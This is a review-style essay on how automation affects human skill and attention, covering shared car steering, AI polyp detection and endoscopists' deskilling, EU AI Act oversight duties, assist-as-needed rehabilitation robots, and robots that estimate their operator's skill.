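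De Winter replies that such a failure, at the worst possible moment, is very rare. He also finds the everyday benefits of shared control small. In one simulator study, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared control, compared with 8.7 cm by hand, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The driver and the motor can also push against each other, for example when one steers to change lanes and the other steers to stay. De Winter suspects that shared control might erode skill as well, though neither side has long-term evidence on this.

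His strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment on steering around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions if the car steers alone, 55 if it guides the driver strongly through the steering wheel, and 228 if it does so weakly.

This is a good argument for letting a reliable machine act alone in an emergency, but a weaker one for asking people to supervise a machine for hours, because the car in this experiment did not depend on the driver to catch its mistakes. Abbink accepts automatic emergency braking for much the same reason, since it acts only when a person could no longer react in time. A car could have both shared steering and emergency braking.

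Petermeijer, the third author, proposes choosing between handing over control and sharing it according to the surroundings. On a simple road, where the car can give a long warning, drivers can safely hand over control and take it back. In busier places, where the warning may be short or absent, they should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In one test-track comparison using the same steering software, drivers preferred shared control when the car passed too close to a parked vehicle. But he notes little evidence that physical involvement keeps people mentally involved. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in Victor's hands-on group were holding the wheel, but the car was turning it for them, so their crashes do not show whether sharing the steering would have kept them alert.

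Some evidence from car owners favours sharing the steering between driver and system. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 40% to 48% less likely than those whose systems switch off to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the system on again each time. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and people who choose different makes of car may differ in other ways. A fairer test would compare the two designs in the same car with the same software for several months, then measure how drivers respond to an unexpected failure and how well they drive with the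 system off.

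## Endoscopists working with AI detection

None of the driving studies compared how well people drove unaided before they got the automation and after months of using it. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while studying the bowel wall on a screen. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas.

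A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate is harder to interpret than an airport screener's hit rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. A rate of 25% could come from a doctor who found every adenoma in a healthy group or from one who missed many in an older group. As with a hit rate, a fall could reflect either lost ability or greater reluctance to act on a doubtful sign.

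Detection software analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall). The doctor decides whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the result depends on how thoroughly the doctor inspects the folds of the bowel. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

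### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors' unassisted performance changed after this software was introduced. Four Polish centres began using it in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI processor switched itself on or off according to the date of the examination, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

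The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Period | AI | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
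|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

The last row of the table is relevant to how well the software itself works. A trial that began after the AI was introduced would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and found a gain of 2.9 points from the AI, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors who examined the control patients were also using AI on other patients.

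### Patients, workload and habits

Patients examined after AI was introduced were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without it, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the period after AI was introduced, compared with 795 in the period before.

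The new patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 among those examined without AI, and more of them were men. Men have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate, but younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients into under 60 and 60 or over, so a patient of 40 counts the same as one of 59. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

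The number of adenomas found per patient fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in doctors. If the doctors had started overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in each patient who had several. In patients with at least one, they found 1.91 on average before the AI and 1.92 after. But the margin of error is about a third of an adenoma either way, which could easily hide the expected drop.

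Doctors were also busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying. A Canadian poster, *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, gives some reason to doubt that a long day alone explains the fall. At a Montreal hospital, the detection rate without AI was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, it dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because doctors tired of the alerts.

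The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for roughly two-thirds of the Polish decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after AI was introduced would have been about 26.4%. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

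Detection was also lower than expected on the days with AI. In a separate randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so doctors starting from 28.4% should have reached about 34% with its help. They reached 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day, whereas a habit of waiting for a box should have lowered it only when no box could appear. The reason could be different patients, a crowded schedule, or a general loss of care in inspecting the bowel, which the AI might itself have caused.

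Skill atrophy is the least likely explanation. The doctors had decades of experience and kept practising without AI, which they still did in nearly half their colonoscopies after its introduction. Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand keep much of that skill for years. If AI did cause the fall, it probably changed how hard or where the doctors looked.

Researchers have some evidence of such changes, but it comes from people who had AI at the time or expected it. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers became worse at detecting cancer when they expected computer support. The Polish doctors could see that the AI was off, so these results would explain their lower detection rate only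 if habits from working with AI carried over from one day to the next.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept that performance fell but object to treating it simply as a loss. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable account of how experts adapt, but better exposure of the bowel wall should have helped the AI find more polyps, and the Polish results with AI show no such increase.

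In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see than most adenomas and that Budzyń and colleagues did not count. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that any loss might be greater for these lesions. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

A hospital could run the detection software on videos of colonoscopies done without AI and count the polyps that appeared on screen but that the doctor missed. A rise in that number would point to poorer recognition or attention, and a change in patients would be a less plausible explanation. The method would not reveal polyps in parts of the bowel that the doctor never brought into view.

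### Following one doctor's detection rate

The Polish doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each before the AI and 34 without it afterwards, too few to say whether any one of them had got worse. Cumulative-sum tracking, usually shortened to CUSUM, is a way to follow a single doctor as the examinations accumulate. In its simplest form, the running score is

score = target rate × number of examinations − number of examinations with an adenoma

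If the target is 25%, a doctor who has found adenomas in 20 patients after 100 examinations has a score of 25 − 20, or +5, and one who has found them in 30 has a score of −5. On a chart, the line rises while a doctor is below the target and falls while the doctor is above it.

The chart also has two limits. The doctor's performance counts as acceptable if the line drops below the lower limit and unacceptable if it rises above the upper one. While the line is between them, there isn't enough evidence to decide. For a chart designed to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20% with about a 5% risk of error either way, the limits would lie about 5.5 above and below zero. A doctor whose rate was really 20% would typically need about 100 examinations to cross the upper limit, so the chart can detect a lasting decline but not a brief one.

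Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They followed 53 endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023. They selected 4,712 of 5,717 eligible patients, half examined with AI and half without, and matched the two groups on age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation. Any deskilling would show up in the 2,356 examinations done without AI.

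Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by their detection rates before the AI was introduced. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started at 25% or more did better than the standard throughout, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. An early conference report, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives overall detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

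These results make a large, lasting decline at this hospital unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that anyone improved. The conference report's evidence of faster learning is that the line lay below the lower limit. But the line can keep falling while a doctor gets worse. With a target of 25%, if a doctor slipped from 40% to 32%, the line would still fall by 7 points per 100 examinations, instead of 15. Only the change in slope would reveal the decline. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI, and doctors may improve over three years anyway.

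*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but this is a mistake, since all 19 were experienced.

Henry and East (2026) raise a more troubling objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it, and Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for a box on the screen to make much difference, and that the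 two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed.

The percentages and counts in the reply do not quite agree. It gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but the counts, 31 and 16 among 2,356 patients in each group, come to 1.3% and 0.7%. For high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, the counts are nearly equal, at 79 and 72, but the percentages are 4.6% and 3.0%. If the counts are right, Henry and East's case is much weaker. The team attributes the difference in cancers to hidden differences between matched patients, but if these can double the number of cancers, they can also distort the adenoma detection rates.

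### Taking the AI away

In a trial published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than an adenoma. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

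| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the inexperienced doctors, those who found the most polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, so the group's overall rate misleadingly suggests that they kept more than half of their gain. If every doctor had returned to their original rate, the group's rate would have been about 35.8%. In an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their original level.

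For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial may also have been a poor test of dependence in this group, because the AI had not improved their results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and removing the AI would have little effect on doctors who had ignored it.

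The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI, so their return to the starting level is more informative. Their examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve with practice in that time. If they would have improved without the AI, it may have slowed their learning without reducing the skill they already had. The trial can't show whether this happened, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and none trained without AI for the whole period.

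Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the doctors in Budzyń's Polish study were still using AI on other days when they did their unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A harmful habit might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result would be closer to the inattention in the laboratory cockpits than to skill atrophy. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies and also worked on the Japanese one, so the disagreement is not between separate groups of researchers.

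Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start and three who learned without it. In the first 1,000 examinations that each did after training, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera, although the records of this were incomplete. They may have learned from the frequent alerts to look more carefully.

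With 6,000 patients, chance differences in who had adenomas are unlikely to explain the result. But the study included only six doctors, and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points whatever their training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials, confirms that AI helps such doctors while they use it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

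There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, Budzyń's, and did not count the Norwegian trial. In radiology, the mammography experiment examined what readers do when they expect help, and does not show whether years of AI use make them worse at reading images alone.

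### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these risks by requiring makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. Makers must also provide the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

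An endoscopist may pass over a suspicious patch because the software has not marked it, and training that covered only false alarms would not address this error.

The Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. EU device rules usually require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis, so polyp detectors should normally count as high-risk. But the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply to them. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, lists medical devices among these products and gives the original date as 2 August 2027.

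Article 14 does not require anyone to test how well doctors perform without AI. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not say how to check that competence or whether to switch the system off during the check. A hospital could probably comply by teaching its doctors about automation bias. This may not be enough, judging by the drivers who hit an obstacle after half an hour of training on their car's limits.

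Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The second proposal resembles the handback in the cockpit experiments, but the evidence for it in endoscopy is mixed. Doctors in both Poland and Japan already did about half their examinations without AI, yet detection fell in Poland and held steady in Japan. None of these studies compared AI-off sessions on a fixed schedule with sessions started when a doctor's score falls.

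Measuring doctors' detection rates separately with and without AI becomes harder as AI use spreads. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from AGA, describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. At that rate, a doctor who does 500 of these a year would do fewer than 100 without AI. With 100 examinations and a true detection rate of 30%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

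## Rehabilitation robots that withdraw help

A stroke often leaves a person with a weak arm or leg. Therapists help patients practise by supporting the limb while the patient tries to move it, and since about 1990 engineers have built robots to do the same. The patient wears a motorised frame on the arm, or on the legs while walking on a treadmill, and the motors supply part of the force. Patients go home without the robot, whereas an endoscopist might have detection software for the rest of a career. Researchers therefore judge the therapy by how well patients move without the robot.

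### Why a perfect movement can teach nothing

The simplest therapy robot moves the limb along the correct path whatever the patient does. Every step or reach looks right, but the patient may be contributing very little. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) cites a study in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs on a treadmill than when therapists helped them by hand.

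*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Reinkensmeyer's group at the University of California, Irvine, found that people slacked without realising it, whether or not they had had a stroke.

A robot that prevents errors also removes information patients need for learning, because the nervous system uses the error in one reach to adjust the next. It changes the task too, since moving an arm that a motor is holding up is physically different from moving it without help.

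In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed a more general idea, the guidance hypothesis. It predicts that a lot of guidance will improve people's performance during practice but make it worse once the guidance is gone. *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* describes one explanation, that learners come to depend on the guidance and stop attending to what they can see and feel for themselves.

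The evidence is mixed. In *The Limitations of Being a Copycat*, novice golfers putted better than a control group while they had sounds or images to guide the swing. Without the guide, they did no better or worse than the control group, either during training or two weeks later. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* tested people on a balance task. Those who got feedback on 67% of attempts improved and kept the improvement, while those who got it on every attempt did not improve. A group who got it on 33% of attempts also showed no significant improvement, so less feedback is not always better. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning to coordinate their arm joints remembered the pattern better if they had heard feedback on every attempt rather than on half of them, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

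Physical guidance may be most useful for learning when to act. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that a joystick guiding children's hands helped them learn to steer, perhaps because it showed them when to start a turn.

Unlike healthy learners, patients who cannot lift an arm need help to practise reaching at all. One stroke patient told Reinkensmeyer's group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Completing the movement also produces sensations that may help the brain to reorganise. The robot therefore has to help enough for the patient to succeed, but not so much that the patient can stop trying.

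### A robot that forgets

Therapists call this "assisting as needed". To turn it into a rule for a robot, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, began with a model of how people adjust their effort from one attempt to the next:

next effort = forgetting factor × current effort + gain × error

The gain is how strongly a person responds to an error. The forgetting factor is the share of the current effort that carries over to the next attempt, so a lower factor means faster forgetting. With a factor of 0.9, a person who makes no error will try 10% less hard next time. The forgetting factor models slacking, which makes sense for a body trying to save energy as well as move accurately.

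Emken and colleagues then looked for the robot behaviour that would minimise a weighted sum of the person's squared error and the robot's squared force. They found a rule of the same form, with an added term for changes in the load. The robot, too, responds to errors, and its effort decays when they are small.

Suppose holding up an arm takes a force of 10, and the error is the part of that force that neither the person nor the robot supplies. The person has a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a gain of 0.2, and the robot has 0.5 for both. After enough attempts, the person settles at supplying 5 and the robot at 2.5, leaving an error of 2.5. The person's next effort is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 5, and the robot's is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5, so neither changes.

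The outcome changes if the robot forgets more slowly:

| Robot's forgetting factor | Person supplies | Robot supplies | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 (never forgets) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that never forgets adds force as long as any error remains and reduces it only when the arm is too high. If the person and the robot both start at zero, the person's effort rises to 2.4 by the third attempt. The error is then only 1.1, too small to sustain that effort. The person gradually eases off and the robot makes up the difference, until the robot supplies all the force. The movement then has no error, but the arm drops if someone switches the robot off.

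The person and the robot both reduce their effort when errors are small, and whichever does so more slowly tends to end up supplying the force. The robot must therefore reduce its force faster than the person does, leaving a small error that prompts the person to do more. Emken's solution does this automatically because it penalizes the robot's force. People's forgetting factor averaged 0.76 in earlier walking experiments, which gives a factor of 0.4 for the robot.

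The gain matters as well. A robot with a factor of 0.95 and a gain of 0.05 would forget more slowly than the person in the example, yet the two would still settle at 5 and 2.5. Emken's solution therefore requires the robot to forget faster than the person, but this requirement does not apply to every possible robot.

The example also shows that this kind of robot reduces slacking without eliminating it. The person supplies 5 with the robot's help but would supply 6.7 alone.

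### Healthy walkers and stroke patients

Emken and colleagues tried the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot attached to one leg imitated an impairment by pushing the leg upwards during each step, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. At first people stepped too high, but over tens of steps they learned to resist the push. The researchers measured this learning by switching the push off without warning, because someone who had learned to resist it would then step too low.

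When the same robot also helped by cancelling part of the push, people's early errors were much smaller. But the help never faded completely, because the robot kept responding to the small variations in everyone's steps. The researchers then made it ignore errors within each person's normal range. The help faded to zero, and when the push stopped, people's steps were off by about as much as after practice without help. Ten people may have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

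The robot therefore let people learn with smaller errors, but it did not help them learn more. Emken and colleagues say the robot may even slow learning, and that exaggerating people's errors can speed it up. They recommend their method for tasks where large errors are dangerous or discouraging, such as walking after an injury.

Four of the walkers also used a robot with a forgetting factor of 0.9, higher than the average person's 0.76. This robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the walkers showed significantly less sign of having learned to resist it.

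Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a similar controller on 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. Each wore a robotic frame called Pneu-WREX on the weak arm and followed a moving target from side to side. The robot learned how much force the arm lacked at each position. When it did not forget, it ended up carrying nearly the whole weight of the arm, even for patients with mild impairments. When it forgot, it gave less help to those who could do more. Their tracking became less accurate, but the average error stayed under 2 cm.

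The researchers set the forgetting rate so that the robot could still bring a completely relaxed arm to the target. Patients worked harder because of the small error along the way, not because they would otherwise have missed the target.

Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener (2010), in *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI*, also found that people with spinal cord injuries made more effort with a more flexible walking robot. They tested 11 people in a single session. None of these experiments tested whether patients recovered better. Wolbrecht and colleagues suggested testing this by training two groups with different forgetting rates. The groups would make nearly the same movements with different amounts of effort, so any difference in recovery would probably come from the effort.

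### Effort and recovery

Most trials with stroke patients measure recovery with the Fugl-Meyer score, which rates arm movement without the robot on a scale from 0 to 66. In *Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training Provided with Pneu-WREX*, Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned patients to the forgetting robot or to ordinary exercises at a table, for 24 one-hour sessions. Among the 26 who completed the trial, the robot group gained 3.0 points on average and the exercise group 0.9.

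Both gains are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers used a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the robot's favour. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. Each group also spent about a sixth of its training time on the other group's therapy, which may have narrowed the difference. Every robot used in the trial had forgetting, so the trial can't show what forgetting contributed. The robot group played computer games that simulated shopping and basketball, and patients found this less boring than the exercises.

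Rigid robots have done badly in some trials. *Technologies and combination therapies for enhancing movement training* describes one in which 48 stroke patients practised walking either in a robot called the Lokomat or with a therapist's help. Walking speed improved about half as much with the robot. Slacking is a plausible reason, but the robot also made every step nearly identical, and people may need some variation to learn. Reinkensmeyer knows of only one other trial in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In that trial, a robot moved patients' wrists while they remained passive.

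To find out whether adapting the help improves recovery, researchers have to compare robots that differ only in how they help. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, found 13 such trials, only two of which compared assist-as-needed control with a fixed form of help. In a trial by Cho and Song, 38 people with mild impairments practised reaching for six weeks. Those given assist-as-needed help gained 4.0 points, significantly more than the 2.0 gained by those given constant guidance. Frullo and colleagues found no significant difference among 14 people with spinal cord injuries, but their trial was too small to detect anything less than a large difference.

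A third trial in the review, by Ellis and colleagues, tested fading. The robot supported less and less of the arm's weight over eight weeks for seven stroke patients, and all of it throughout for seven others. The patients whose support faded gained more strength and could reach over a larger area. This is evidence for withdrawing help, but not for adjusting the withdrawal to each patient.

Other trials suggest that more help can be better. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* describes a trial with 13 patients who practised grasping with a hand robot. Those who had help throughout gained 9.1 points, compared with 5.8 for those who had none in the first half of the training. But the groups were poorly matched. The patients who had help throughout were an average of 14 months past their strokes, and the others 58 months.

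Rowe and colleagues took more care to isolate the effect of the amount of help in *Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model* (2017). They gave 30 patients either enough help to succeed in 82% of their finger movements or only enough to succeed in 55%. They designed the training so that both groups made the same number of movements with the same effort. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their hand function improved, and the patients who got more help were more motivated. Generous help may therefore do little harm as long as patients keep trying.

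The right amount of help probably depends on the patient. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* concludes that severely impaired patients do better with more help and mildly impaired ones with less, though the levels of help were not randomly assigned.

Choudhuri and colleagues pooled nine of their 13 trials, with 272 stroke patients. The average result favoured the experimental form of help by 0.43 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.86, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The average is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation, because the trials made such different comparisons, including help against no help. The review also excluded trials in which one group seemed to have participated more actively than the other. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of physical help, but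 the main purpose of assist-as-needed control is to make patients participate more.

Adaptive robots clearly make patients work harder during a session. The evidence that they also improve recovery comes mainly from Cho and Song's trial. None of these studies compared adaptive withdrawal with the same withdrawal on a fixed schedule. Researchers could do this by pairing patients and giving one of each pair the sequence of help that the robot had chosen for the other. The cockpit researchers did something similar when they switched on automatic tracking at times another participant had chosen.

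Most patients may need something other than better control of the robot's force. Reinkensmeyer estimates that about 30% of patients get a clinically significant benefit from robotic therapy. His group found that people with a poor sense of where their fingers are did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training, and he also stresses how much practice recovery requires. Engineers are still working on slacking, however, as in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*.

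### From movement to judgement

In the laboratory cockpits, people paid less attention to gauges that a computer seemed to be handling. If checking a machine is a kind of effort and people rarely see it fail, Emken's equation similarly predicts that they will check less and less. This is only an analogy, because the researchers fitted the equation to leg movements. They were unsure whether it would even describe rehabilitation, which takes months, whereas their walkers adapted within minutes.

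Errors are also harder for a machine to measure in tasks that depend on judgement. Pneu-WREX could measure errors continuously because it had a target position for the patient's hand. Polyp-detection software cannot measure a doctor's errors in the same way, because it has no record of the polyps that both it and the doctor missed. It would need cases with known answers, like the planted images in airport screening.

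The person may not notice the error either. A patient can see at once that the hand has fallen behind the target, and tries harder, but a doctor who overlooks a polyp usually sees nothing wrong. An unnoticed error has a gain of zero in the equation, so withdrawing help would not prompt the doctor to look more carefully unless someone pointed out the miss.

Help with judgement is also harder to reduce by degrees. A robot can carry 30% of an arm's weight, and a car can supply part of the steering, but software either marks a polyp or does not. An assist-as-needed robot works by letting the patient make small errors, and a hand that strays 2 cm from its target does no damage. A designer could delay the polyp mark or omit it in some cases, but a missed growth might become a cancer, so doctors would have to train this way on recorded examinations or with a colleague checking their work.

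## Robots that estimate their operator's skill and trust

A rehabilitation robot can withdraw help without estimating the patient's skill, because it responds directly to the patient's errors. Most machines lack such a direct signal, so a machine that adapts to skill or trust has to infer them from what the user does, which can be ambiguous. Someone steering a robot by remote control may do well because they are skilled or because the robot is helping, and may leave the robot alone because they trust it or because they have stopped watching.

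### What a success reveals about skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from computer tutoring, is the simplest way to make such an inference. It assumes that a person either has mastered a skill or has not, and revises the probability of mastery after every attempt. After a success, the rule is

new estimate = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × luck]

Here P is the estimate before the attempt, slip is the chance that a master fails, and luck is the chance that a novice succeeds.

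Suppose an operator is learning to drive a robot through a narrow doorway, and the estimated probability that they have mastered the task is 0.4. Operators who have mastered it fail 10% of the time, and novices succeed by luck 20% of the time. One success raises the estimate to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. A failure would have lowered it to 0.08.

If the robot steers away from the door frame, so that a novice gets through 80% of the time, a success raises the estimate only to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.48), or 0.43. The operator would need 13 assisted successes in a row to raise it as far as one unassisted success does. Software that ignored the robot's help would raise the estimate to 0.93 after two assisted successes, and might then withdraw the help from a novice who fails four times in five without it.

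The method also allows for learning. If a novice has a 10% chance of mastering the skill on each attempt, the estimate after the success rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.78. The standard version has no step for forgetting, so a high estimate stays high through months without practice. To detect skill atrophy, a machine would need such a step and recent attempts that the operator made without help.

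### Choosing how much help to give

Once a robot has estimated its operator's skill, it must still decide how much help to give. It can do this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when something important is hidden. The designer lists the possible hidden states, the available actions, what the robot might observe after each action, and a reward for each outcome. The planner keeps a probability for every hidden state and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

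The probabilities of the observations can depend on the robot's action, so a clean run with full help can be weaker evidence of skill than a clean run without it. A planner can also choose an action partly for the information it will produce. For example, withdrawing help at the doorway for one attempt would probably make a novice fail, but it may be worthwhile if the result determines the level of help for the next hundred attempts.

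*Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy* (Milliken and Hollinger, 2017) used a POMDP to adjust how much a simulated robot helped its driver. People steered the robot around obstacles with four keys. The hidden state was whether the driver was a beginner or an expert. After each map, the program recorded whether the driver had hit no obstacles, a few or many, and whether the map was easy or hard. It then revised its estimate of the driver's skill and chose one of four levels of help for the next map. At higher levels, the robot slowed down more near obstacles and turned away from them more strongly, though drivers could override it by holding a key down.

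Fourteen people drove 30 maps this way. Those with a higher estimated chance of being beginners hit more obstacles, but this is partly circular because the estimate was based on their collisions. They also took longer to finish, which is better evidence that the estimate reflected skill because the program did not use their times.

Everyone then drove five more maps twice, once with the most help and once with the least. With the most help, they hit 1.6 obstacles on average instead of 3.1, but spent 72 seconds pressing keys instead of 56, perhaps because they were working against the robot. Full help prevented an average of 3.5 collisions for each of the four drivers classified as beginners, compared with 0.7 for each of the ten experts. Both groups spent about 16 seconds longer pressing keys.

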